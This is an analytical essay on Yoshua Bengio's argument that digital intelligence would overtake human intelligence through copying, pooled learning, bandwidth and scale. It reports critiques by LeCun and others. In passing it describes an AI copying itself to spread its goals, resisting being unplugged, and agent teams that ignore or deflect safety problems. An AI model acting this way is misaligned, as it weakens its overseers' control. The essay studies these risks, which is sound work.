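# Yoshua Bengio's argument that digital intelligence has advantages over human intelligence

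## Bengio's argument and its three statements in 2023

In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that a machine able to learn as well as a human would go on to surpass humans. Such a machine would be software running on digital computers, so its owners could copy it onto any number of them. The copies could share what each had learned far faster than people can teach one another and take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they would not age. This was one premise in Bengio's longer argument that humans could lose control of AI. The premise applies only if someone builds such a machine, and it does not depend on when that happens.

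Bengio made the argument three times in about nine weeks. He published a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), on 22 May and a list of questions and answers, the *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), on 24 June. On 25 July he submitted the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a subcommittee of the US Senate.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, one of the largest academic institutes for deep learning, the approach behind current AI systems. He has worked on artificial neural networks since the 1980s. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety with a panel from 30 countries, as he mentions in *Reasoning through arguments against taking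 AI safety seriously*.

For most of that career he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. Later in 2023 he described how his view changed in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of AI systems whose behaviour departs from human intentions. Bengio understood the reasoning but still thought that AI research was on a good path. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its failures.

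GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability that Bengio thought neural networks most lacked. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and longer training or better data, without fundamentally changing the design. He had also spent over two years on his own method that might close the reasoning gap. These developments made his old estimate hard to keep. He signed the open letter calling for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4.

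In the FAQ, Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, and he gave the new range as a 95% confidence interval. In the later essay, he gave the same 5 to 20 years for *human-level* AI, with 90% confidence. Using the same range for both milestones fits his argument, because if digital hardware turns a human-level system into a superhuman one almost at once, the two dates nearly coincide.

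Bengio based the range on personal judgement, without a calculation, and his fellow laureates did not share all of his reasoning. He said in the testimony that Hinton thought researchers probably already knew the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought that parts of reasoning were still missing. Bengio added that a breakthrough on those parts could be close.

### Hypothesis 1 and the basic terms

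A few terms recur in all three texts. A neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, its *weights* or parameters, which training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and the program that uses them can run the network on any suitable computer. Each running copy is an *instance*, and many instances can share the same weights. The nearest human equivalent to the weights is the pattern of connections in a brain, which nobody can copy into another brain. *Bandwidth* is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. It is low for speech and very high for the links between computers in a data centre.

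Bengio's argument depends on computers being able to have human-level intelligence, so he opened the May post with Hypothesis 1, which says that human-level intelligence is possible because "brains are biological machines". He reasoned that if people could work out the principles behind human intelligence, they should be able to build AI at least as intelligent as humans. He described this as the general consensus among scientists and saw only two ways to reject it. One could hold that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient, or one could reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence, and even consciousness, comes down to causal relationships and computations that do not depend, at some level, on the material that carries them out. On this view, neurons and silicon chips can carry out the same computations, much as two very different computers can run the same program.

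The second option deserves more discussion than Bengio gave it. He cited a consensus among biologists that the brain is a complex machine. Someone who thinks that intelligence depends on living tissue can accept this and still deny that a computer could match the brain, so the hypothesis also depends on functionalism. But the argument needs only the part of functionalism that concerns intelligence, not consciousness, because a computer that outperformed people at planning or persuasion would do so whether or not it was conscious.

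Bengio headed Hypothesis 1 with the claim that human-level AI is possible. A few lines later he restated it as the much stronger claim that "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities". He did not think in 2023 that researchers had all of those principles, and in the FAQ he agreed with an imagined critic that fundamental pieces were missing. He defended only the weaker claim, that human-level AI is possible, and the rest of his argument depends on someone finding the missing pieces.

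### The three texts compared

Bengio wrote each text for a different purpose, and the argument has a different job in each.

| | May post | FAQ | Senate testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2023 | 22 May | 24 June | 25 July |
| Purpose | To set out definitions, hypotheses and claims about how a dangerous AI could arise | To answer people who see no need to worry | To advise senators on regulation and research |
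| Place of the argument | Hypothesis 2, a numbered premise | Answer A3b, a supporting point | A paragraph on where recent progress may lead |
| Advantages named | Copying, pooled experience, fast reading | Learning in parallel, fast exchange of parameters, larger datasets | Fast learning across connected computers, easy copying, very long life |
| Central wording | "would generally surpass human intelligence" | "can bring additional advantages over biological intelligence" | "suggests" and "might" in the summary, "will likely surpass" in the body |

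The May post has the tightest structure of the three. Hypothesis 2 states that a computer with human-level learning would overtake humans "because of additional technological advantages". Bengio combined Hypotheses 1 and 2 to reach his first claim, that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, and his later claims about rogue AI build on it. Without Hypothesis 2, he would have shown only that machines could equal people. He supported Hypothesis 2 with existing engineering, citing research on training one network across many computers, but conceded that evolution had given brains some useful tricks for learning that AI systems still lacked.

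Bengio states the argument more loosely in the FAQ. He explained that he wrote it partly for himself, because "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In the third question, an imagined critic objects that nobody knows what a superhuman AI would look like, so trying to prevent its risks now is a waste of time. Bengio first cites his shortened timeline, then adds in answer A3b that digital technology can bring advantages even if researchers do not fully master the principles of human intelligence.

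The FAQ's claim differs from the one in May, because the advantages no longer come on top of human-level learning but could partly make up for a method of learning that is still worse than the human one. This condition is easier to meet, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since a system can read far more than any person and still reason badly. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio likened ChatGPT to a savant that knew more facts than any human without being smarter. Fast reading and fast communication may bring superhuman AI closer, as he argued, but they had not produced it by themselves.

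The testimony returns to the conditional form of the May text and adds lifespan, an advantage that neither earlier text lists. Bengio wrote that AI systems "can last virtually indefinitely", whereas human brains depend on bodies that age. Copying already appears in the May text, although the FAQ mentions it only in a separate answer, as one reason why people might find it hard to unplug a dangerous AI.

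Bengio did not make the comparison in his opening statement at the Senate hearing. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he discussed the new timelines, four factors that governments could influence, and recommendations. He also left the argument out of the summary on his blog that day, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*. For the committee, the argument was background to a case for regulation. Bengio later revised the testimony as an essay for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024).

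Bengio's wording varied in how confident it was, with no steady trend. The heading of Hypothesis 2 uses "would generally surpass", but the explanation beneath it says that computing technology is "likely" to give AI general cognitive superiority. The summary of the testimony is milder still, saying that the nature of digital computers "suggests" that human-level systems "might then" have significant intellectual advantages, but in the body of the same document Bengio wrote that such systems "will likely surpass human intelligence in most cognitive tasks". The last version, in his essay on changing his mind, was the firmest. There he wrote that from the principles of human-level intelligence "we will automatically get superhuman AI systems".

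So Bengio's use of "might" in July was not a retreat. But he reported no new finding between July and the later essay that would justify "automatically", and "likely" better reflects what his reasons can support.

Bengio also changed his term for the resulting AI. In May he wrote of "superintelligent" AI, smarter than humans across the board. In the FAQ he used "superhuman" for AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and in the testimony for AI that surpasses them in most cognitive tasks. A system could meet either of these lower standards and still be worse than people at some things. The testimony also defines human-level AI as "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks", which overlaps with its description of superhuman AI. Anyone checking the prediction against later systems has to choose one of these standards first.

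### The debt to Hinton

Bengio linked the argument to Hinton in all three texts. In answer A3b of the FAQ, he sent readers to a talk by Hinton, "especially starting around 21m37s". In the testimony, he wrote that Hinton had emphasised the idea "in a recent conference". He didn't name the talk in either text, but in the later essay he credited the same argument to Hinton's "Cambridge talk in May". Hinton gave that public lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", on 25 May 2023, and one of its hosts describes it in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Hinton used the title again for a conference keynote, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), on 10 July, too late for Bengio to cite in the FAQ.

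Bengio published the May post three days before the Cambridge lecture, so he cannot have taken Hypothesis 2 from the lecture. However, he thanked Hinton for comments on a draft of the post, without saying which points they concerned.

In his lecture, Hinton compared two kinds of computation. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but they can all run exactly the same model. Copies of the model can therefore learn from different data and pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. A low-power analog computer, closer to biology, could learn by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, but its knowledge would be lost when that hardware failed, and passing it on to a newer machine would be slow and difficult.

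Hinton described analog computation as "mortal". This is the most likely source of the remark about ageing in Bengio's testimony, since the idea appears in the lecture but in neither of Bengio's earlier texts. In a later abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton wrote that the ability to run one model on different hardware "makes the model immortal". The model can survive even if a particular computer breaks.

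Hinton and Bengio started from somewhat different premises. Hinton started from the hardware. He concluded that big digital systems probably gain knowledge much more effectively than brains do, and that they could overtake people in intelligence before long. Bengio started by assuming a machine that already learns like a human and asked what digital hardware would add. Hinton's version does not require the machine to match human learning first, but it does require that an advantage in acquiring knowledge amount to an advantage in intelligence. The abstract of his lecture contains no separate argument for that step.

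By October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had included the comparison in a joint paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. In the published version (Bengio et al., 2024), they reduced it to one sentence: AI systems can "act faster, absorb more knowledge, and communicate at higher bandwidth" than humans. They added that developers can scale these systems up with immense computing resources and replicate them "by the millions", but again left out lifespan. The 25 authors, among them the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, used the comparison to support their view that there is no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human level. They did not make the comparison conditional on human-level learning or claim that the advantages add up to superior intelligence, so a reader could accept all of them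 and still doubt Hypothesis 2.

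## How copying, communication, scale and durability work as advantages

The advantages Bengio lists all come from the speed of digital hardware and from a network's weights being a file, which a computer can copy, send and store without changing it.

### Copying and pooled learning

In the May post, Bengio described an AI system that copies itself onto as many computers as it can reach and then benefits from "the acquired experience of all its clones". This combines three operations with different resource requirements and effects, though he presented them as one advantage.

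Copying a trained model's weights produces a second model that performs as well as the first. Training a large model can take months, but sending the finished weights to another data centre takes minutes or hours. Running many instances multiplies the work the model can do, though each instance needs computing power. The system gains knowledge only by merging what the instances have learned.

Engineers routinely merge what copies of a large network learn when they train it on many computers. In the standard method, every machine starts with an identical copy of the weights and a different part of the training data. Each machine runs some of its examples through the network, measures the errors and computes a *gradient*, a list showing how the error would change with a small change in each weight. The machines exchange and average their gradients, and every copy then makes the same small change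 to its weights to reduce the average error.

Suppose that one weight stands at 0.50 on three machines, and that their separate data call for corrections of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three machines set the weight to 0.52. They do this for every weight at once and then repeat the process with new examples. With *k* machines, the rule is

new *w* = *w* − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*

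where *w* is the list of weights, each *g* is the gradient from one machine, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

When copies of a model each process an equal part of a batch of examples and average their gradients, the result equals the gradient for the whole batch. Apart from rounding, the copies therefore reach the same weights as a single machine that had processed the whole batch, and each copy learns from examples it never processed. By contrast, three students who each attend a third of the lectures would have to teach one another the rest.

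Bengio cited two publications to show that pooled learning works. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described a Google system that could train one network on tens of thousands of processor cores. Each copy of the network trained on a share of the data and sent gradients to a central store of the weights. The copies did not wait for one another, so they often worked from slightly outdated weights. Dean and colleagues had little theoretical evidence that this was safe, but it worked well in practice. They trained a speech model in less than a tenth of the time a single graphics processor needed to reach the same accuracy.

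Konečný, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning*, studied how to train a model on data spread across many devices, typically mobile phones with slow connections. Each phone uses its own data to compute an update to the current model and sends only the update to a server, which combines the updates into a new model. This is closer to Bengio's picture of clones with separate experiences, because the data stay on the phone. Konečný and colleagues also found ways to reduce the communication needed by a factor of about a hundred.

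Distance makes merging harder because the chips normally update one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the news site Transformer. A method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets them communicate less often. Each group of machines trains its own copy for many steps, then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The system applies the average of these changes to a shared model, from which every group continues training. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), DiLoCo matches standard training at predicting text with up to 8 copies, but researchers have done little testing of such models on later tasks.

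In 2026 a Google team used a newer version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, as Douillard reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026). According to the technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the central program in this version merges the copies that are ready instead of waiting for slow or broken groups, and it gives more influence to copies that have processed more text.

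Others have merged learning over the open internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained by contributors who could join and leave freely. It performed competitively with models trained in one place with similar or larger computing budgets. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) describes a 40-day run on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, that produced a model with 8.6 billion weights. Each participant held only one part of the model and nobody had all the weights, so a group can pool learning even when no member can copy the result.

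The largest developers have had less need to spread their training across multiple sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines how a training run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will build much bigger single sites first.

These results support Bengio's claim that merging works, and they extend it well beyond a single data centre. They don't show that clones could work apart for months and then combine everything they had learned. The participants in all of these systems train one shared model towards one objective and combine their work often. Copies that drift far apart may store the same skill in different ways, and averaging them could then damage both. Dean and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody knew whether averaging would work for networks that had settled on different solutions. DiLoCo shows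 that some drift is harmless, but anyone who wants pooled learning still has to plan for regular merging from the start.

### Communication

In the FAQ, Bengio wrote that computers can exchange "trillions of model parameters", while humans exchange "a few bits per second via language". A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, as in a modern data centre, can send them in 40 seconds. The links between the four regions in Douillard's experiment carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and would take between 53 minutes and 2.2 hours to send the same model.

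The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second. The French research organisation CNRS explains the method in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. A syllable carries more information when it is harder to guess. It carries 5 bits if the listener has to choose between 32 possible syllables, and 8 bits if there are 256. Multiplying the bits per syllable by the number of syllables per second gives nearly the same rate for every language. At 39 bits per second, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 13,000 years to convey 16 trillion bits. Bengio's "few bits" is therefore too low by a factor of about ten, but this hardly matters because the data-centre link is ten billion times faster than speech.

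But a bit of weights is worth less than a bit of speech. The figure of 39 counts only what a listener could not have predicted, whereas the 16 trillion counts all the storage, including repetitive content. A standard digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry the same speech, and at that rate sending the 16 trillion bits would take about eight years instead of 13,000. Standard training also sends far more bits than it needs. In simulations by Douillard's team, it required 198 gigabits per second between data centres, while the new method required 0.84. In real experiments, models trained in the two ways had average benchmark scores of 64.4% and 64.1%.

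Speech also relies on what the listener already knows. *Characterizing the Typical Information Curves of Diverse Languages* describes language as a code that the listener converts back into an approximation of the speaker's meaning. "The bridge is closed" carries perhaps 30 bits, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the roads. A full set of weights has to include the equivalent of the driver's knowledge of the roads as well as the news that the bridge is closed.

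The advantage remains after these corrections. Even if one bit of speech were worth a million bits of weights, the data-centre link would still be about ten thousand times faster than speech. Weights can also carry skills that people cannot put into words. A surgeon can explain only part of how to operate, so a trainee needs years of practice to learn the rest, but a copy of a trained network has its skills as soon as it runs.

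A network can use another network's weights only if both have the same design, and two instances with identical weights gain nothing by exchanging them until further training changes one. Instances that work together on a task usually send each other text instead. They can read and write text much faster than people can, but this is a smaller advantage than exchanging trillions of parameters.

### Reading

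Fast communication between machines also explains how a model can take in so much text. In his testimony, Bengio said ChatGPT had absorbed a substantial fraction of the text on the internet in a few months. He said this would take a person reading every day "tens of thousands of human lives", but he did not show how he reached that number.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day reads 120,000 words a day, or about 3 billion in 70 years. The table applies this rate to several amounts of text. A *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes, is counted as three-quarters of a word.

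| Amount of text | Words | Reading lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of the model in *Agora* (500 billion tokens) | 375 billion | about 120 |
| Training text of the model described by Lidin and colleagues (1.1 trillion tokens) | 825 billion | about 270 |
| A round figure for a very large dataset | 10 trillion | about 3,300 |
| Smallest amount that would take 10,000 lifetimes | 31 trillion | 10,000 |

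Bengio's figure would therefore require either more text or a slower reader. At one hour a day instead of eight, reading 10 trillion words would take about 26,000 lifetimes, but that doesn't fit well with his description of someone who spends every day reading. Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models of 2026 train on tens of trillions of tokens. A full-time reader would need 10,000 lifetimes only if the dataset had more than about 40 trillion tokens, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT probably trained on much less.

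His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, since nobody can read for even two lifetimes. The calculation doesn't show how much a model retains from the text it processes, or that many machines divide up the dataset and merge their corrections. A thousand people could divide up a library in the same way, but none of them would end up knowing everything in it.

### Scale

In July 2024, Bengio gave the ability to run many instances of a model a larger role in his argument. Responding to people who expected AI to reach human level but go no further, he argued that a system could surpass that level without having every human ability, as long as it matched the best humans at AI research. One trained model with this skill would provide "hundreds of thousands of instances able to work uninterruptedly". They would multiply the AI research workforce, perhaps within a single company, and build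 more capable AI, which would speed up research again. AI might then go from human level to superintelligence in only months.

Many instances of a model can run at once because training it takes far more computation than running a single instance. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the computers used for training can afterwards run many instances of the finished model. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. A cluster that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore produce about 30 trillion in the next 100 days, or 3.5 million per second. If each instance wrote 10 tokens per second, about 450 words a minute, the cluster could run 350,000 of them. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at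 training and the instances would also have to read, but the estimate supports the scale Bengio assumed.

Many instances can run at once without the fast links that merging requires. Bengio compared this to GPT-4, which can serve millions of people in parallel because each conversation runs separately. An instance can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job.

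This argument assumes less than Hypothesis 2 does, because the machine has to match humans only at AI research. The harder step is showing that more researchers would lead to faster progress. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, and their experiments need the same chips that the copies run on. Doubling the number of copies may therefore speed up research by much less than a factor of two. Even a modest gain could still build up if each new model made the next one easier to develop, provided the problems did not become harder at the same rate.

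In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used these advantages again to answer a different objection, that language models may be limited to human ability because they learn largely by imitating human text. They replied that a model imitates almost all written sources, not a single person, and can draw on more knowledge than any individual has. It can also write its own software tools, and it can search through huge numbers of options, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in the board game Go. Millions of instances could work together over fast connections, while people are limited by the speed of speech and writing and by the difficulty of coordinating individuals who are all different. They concluded that self-replication alone may be enough for an imitating system to surpass human capabilities.

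A large company can already do far more than any of its employees, so a million copies of an AI system would have to outperform large organisations of people to surpass humans in a meaningful sense. Fast communication is one reason to expect that they would, and shared goals could be another. Bengio and colleagues suggested that an AI system might treat its "self" as a set of goals rather than as one particular instance. Such a system would have a reason to make copies with the same goals, and those copies would have fewer conflicts of interest than human colleagues do. The researchers offered reasoning but no experiment for this conjecture about future systems.

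### Durability

Bengio told senators that AI systems could last almost indefinitely. His claim relied on the weights being separate from the hardware, a property Hinton had called immortality. A developer can keep the weights in several places, check each copy for errors and restore a damaged copy from an intact one. Because the weights are stored as digits, a copy of a copy is as good as the original.

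Training can also survive hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated a cluster of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, which amounts to one failure every 13 seconds across the cluster. The cluster spent only 18% of its time on useful work when every failure stopped all the chips, but 86% when the chips were divided into 16 independent groups that could each continue on their remaining chips. Douillard reported that in tests with artificial failures, training continued after entire groups were lost, and the groups rejoined when they recovered. His team also combined two generations of chips in one run without harming the model's performance, so a network can keep learning while engineers replace its hardware.

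Human knowledge also outlives individual people, through books and teaching, but each new expert needs decades to acquire it. A neural network needs to be trained only once, and every later copy starts with everything the network learned.

The saved weights preserve only what the network had learned by the time they were saved. They do not include the temporary state of a running instance, such as the text it is working on and its unfinished calculations. Bengio was right that computers can copy this state too, but someone has to save it before the machine stops. Fixed weights also go out of date because they contain nothing about later events. Further training can add new knowledge, but it changes the weights and may weaken older skills. The developer can also keep the old weights, but only as a separate model that lacks the new knowledge.

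The file can be used decades later only if someone has kept the weights and the program that runs them, and has a suitable computer and electricity.

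## Whether these advantages make machines superior overall

Bengio's critics mostly accept that software is easy to copy and that data-centre links are fast. They doubt that these advantages make machines more intelligent overall, or that intelligence alone determines who has power. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar division in the wider debate about existential risk from AI. For *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests with opposing views disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts.

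### How much people take in

Bengio wrote in the May post that the brain has a huge capacity but its "input/output channels are bandwidth-limited" compared with computers, which limits how much one person can take in. LeCun thinks people take in a great deal, mostly through their eyes. In the slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), he calculated how much a young child sees.

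LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has seen slightly more data than the training text of a typical large language model contains. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, in its first four years. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, and LeCun assumed that each carries one byte per second. That makes 2 megabytes per second, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes over the four years. He put the model's training text at 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read.

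LeCun had made the same argument at Harvard two years earlier, in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), with different numbers.

| | 2024 lecture | 2026 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Rate per optic-nerve fibre | 10 bytes per second | 1 byte per second |
| Child's visual data | 11 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
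| Child's data compared with the text | about 55 times as much | about 1.2 times as much |

The child's lead almost vanished, mainly because LeCun cut the rate per fibre by a factor of ten. Both rates are plausible. The Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a fibre can carry up to about 100 bits, or 12 bytes, per second when the eye receives a very strong stimulus. Ordinary scenes would produce less.

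Very little of this data affects what people do. Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the smaller figure as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. An expert typist produces about 10 characters a second, and each carries only about 1 bit because English is predictable. Hitting a key harder adds no information because the text stays the same. A champion at solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Reading is among the fastest activities in Zheng and Meister's survey, at 28 to 45 bits per second.

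At 10 bits per second, a child would gain about 72 megabytes in 16,000 hours, less than a millionth of what LeCun counted. He could answer that children learn about gravity and solid objects without deliberate effort, so a measure of behaviour misses most of what they learn. Zheng and Meister answered this objection by citing an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The edges the kittens saw covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so even a brain that learned the new range perfectly would gain only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this example is too narrow to settle the matter, because edges follow one simple pattern across the whole field of view, whereas a child has to learn separately how cups, dogs and faces behave.

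Bengio's bandwidth claim holds for everything that people express and for what they take in deliberately, including text. It holds even for vision, since LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes per second is 16 million bits per second, and a 400-gigabit data-centre link is 25,000 times faster. However, a small child has taken in about as much data as a language model, in a different form, so people's lower bandwidth does not mean that they learn from less data.

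Computers can learn from visual data too. By LeCun's own figures, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, and the video model V-JEPA 2 trained on 1 million hours, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. If the child still understands the physical world better, as LeCun maintains, the reason must be how children learn rather than how much they see.

LeCun often compares how quickly people and machines learn. He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. He thinks machines will need a *world model* to do the same, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts "the next state of the world" (Brown University, 2026). He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, builds such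 models.

None of this contradicts Hypothesis 2, which starts from a machine that already learns as well as a human. LeCun denies that language models will learn that well, but he agrees that some machine will. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In his slides, he predicts that they will eventually surpass humans.

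Bengio also has an answer to the objection that AI can't do physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table. In his July 2024 reply to critics, he defined human-level AI by cognitive tasks and excluded problems that require physical action. He accepted that robotics lagged behind, but expected an AI with the skills of a robotics researcher to speed it up. LeCun's lectures give some support to this optimism. In 2024 he said language models were not good at reasoning, planning and mathematics, among other things. By 2026 he was asking why AI could win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but not clear a table. A machine that learned to drive from 20 hours of practice would answer much of his remaining objection, but his doubts will look stronger if video models keep growing and still need thousands of times more practice than a teenager.

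### Evolution's head start and the cost of energy

Bengio conceded in May 2023 that evolution has given brains tricks for learning. Researchers call these tricks *inductive biases*, built-in assumptions that help a learner get more from each example. Bengio suggested that some are in the brain's architecture and others in the way it learns.

In vision, for example, an edge looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right, so a visual system does not have to learn to detect edges separately at every point. Zheng and Meister describe how the retina takes advantage of this. Its many millions of neurons come in only about 100 types, and each type repeats across the field of view. Convolutional networks, which LeCun pioneered in the 1980s, similarly apply one small set of weights across the whole image.

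So researchers can build at least some of evolution's assumptions into machines, as Bengio hoped, but they have not yet matched whatever helps children learn to talk. Babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*.

Brains also use far less energy. Bengio put a brain at about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the processors that train large models, at around a million watts. That ratio of about 80,000 to 1 understates the difference, because it allows only 100 watts per processor and current ones draw several hundred. *More than MACs* (2025) equates the energy needed for learning over 25 years of human life with that needed to train a model of 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

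Bengio thought this difference in energy use could also favour machines. Brains had to evolve to run on little energy, which may have ruled out designs that engineers can now try.

Copying also spreads the energy used in training across many instances. Running a million-watt cluster for 100 days takes 2.4 gigawatt-hours, about 900 times what a brain uses in 25 years, but the developer only has to train the model once. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same cluster might then run up to 350,000 instances of it. Each would draw about 3 watts, or about 11 if the processors used 400 watts each. The comparison is rough because an instance that only writes text does less than a brain does, but these figures remove much of the brain's apparent lead in operating energy.

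Bengio concedes that the brain is still better than machines at learning from few examples. Hypothesis 2 assumes a machine with human-level learning from the start, so his concession affects how soon such a machine might arrive more than what would happen afterwards.

### Whether copies learn from use

Merging what copies have learned works well during training, but the models people use in 2026 mostly stop learning when training ends. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that models "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. If a model does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to collect new data and rebuild it. Children, by contrast, decide for themselves when to explore a toy, watch someone use it or follow instructions.

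Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set cannot solve this, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases missing from the data. *Visual General Intelligence* (2026) makes the same criticism of computer vision, where the only known fix is to add data and retrain. *More than MACs* reports that, as of 2025, no method allowed a large language model to choose what to learn and update all its weights efficiently.

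A running instance can still use new information from the text of its current task, and it can save notes for other instances to read. But its weights stay the same, so the information helps only while someone supplies the notes, and skills that are hard to put into words are not passed on at all. To make any improvement last, a developer has to collect records of use, select from them and train the model again. For now, instances of a deployed model are more like colleagues with the same education and shared files than like the clones Bengio described.

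Bengio could answer that slow pooling is still a large advantage, since one round of retraining on records of millions of conversations can improve every later copy. He could add that digital hardware allows weights to change after release. Dupoux and colleagues treat the problem as solvable with better designs. They propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting and a controller that switches between them, but this is a research plan and they have not built the system.

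LeCun even relies on pooled learning for a project of his own, Tapestry, described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Tapestry would extend federated learning, which Konečný and colleagues studied for phones, to countries, universities and companies with private data. LeCun thinks the resulting model could outperform closed models.

In a stricter test, developers would have copies of one model spend months learning different jobs and then merge them. If the merged model could do every job without losing older skills, Bengio's picture of clones would be right. If developers still had to retrain the model from the records, the copies would pool experience only as fast as developers could process it.

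### Whether more agents can do more

Bengio's argument about hundreds of thousands of AI researchers requires instances to work together, though not to merge their weights. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not help reliably.

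The study concerned safety, so it does not show that AI teams get less done. But it weakens the hope that shared goals will let teams of AI copies avoid the problems of human teams. Agents that share a goal can still each act as if another agent has checked the work. Human managers use similar remedies, so this looks like an organisational problem that developers can reduce.

A mathematical result suggests what large teams of AI agents can achieve. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, which would take a single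 agent a century.

One successful run does not show what 100 agents would have done, or what a weaker model would have done with 10,000, so it is unclear how much the number of agents contributed. Perhaps a few agents found the key idea while the rest followed dead ends. Using many agents would still have helped in that case, because nobody knew beforehand which ones would succeed, but the benefit would have come from more attempts rather than teamwork.

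The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Researchers could measure the effect of adding copies of a model by running repeated trials on the same set of unsolved problems and changing only how many copies work on them. Bengio's argument from scale would be much stronger if the success rate kept rising as the number of copies grew into the thousands. If it levelled off after a few dozen, extra copies would mainly let a developer work on more problems at once.

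### Tools and institutions

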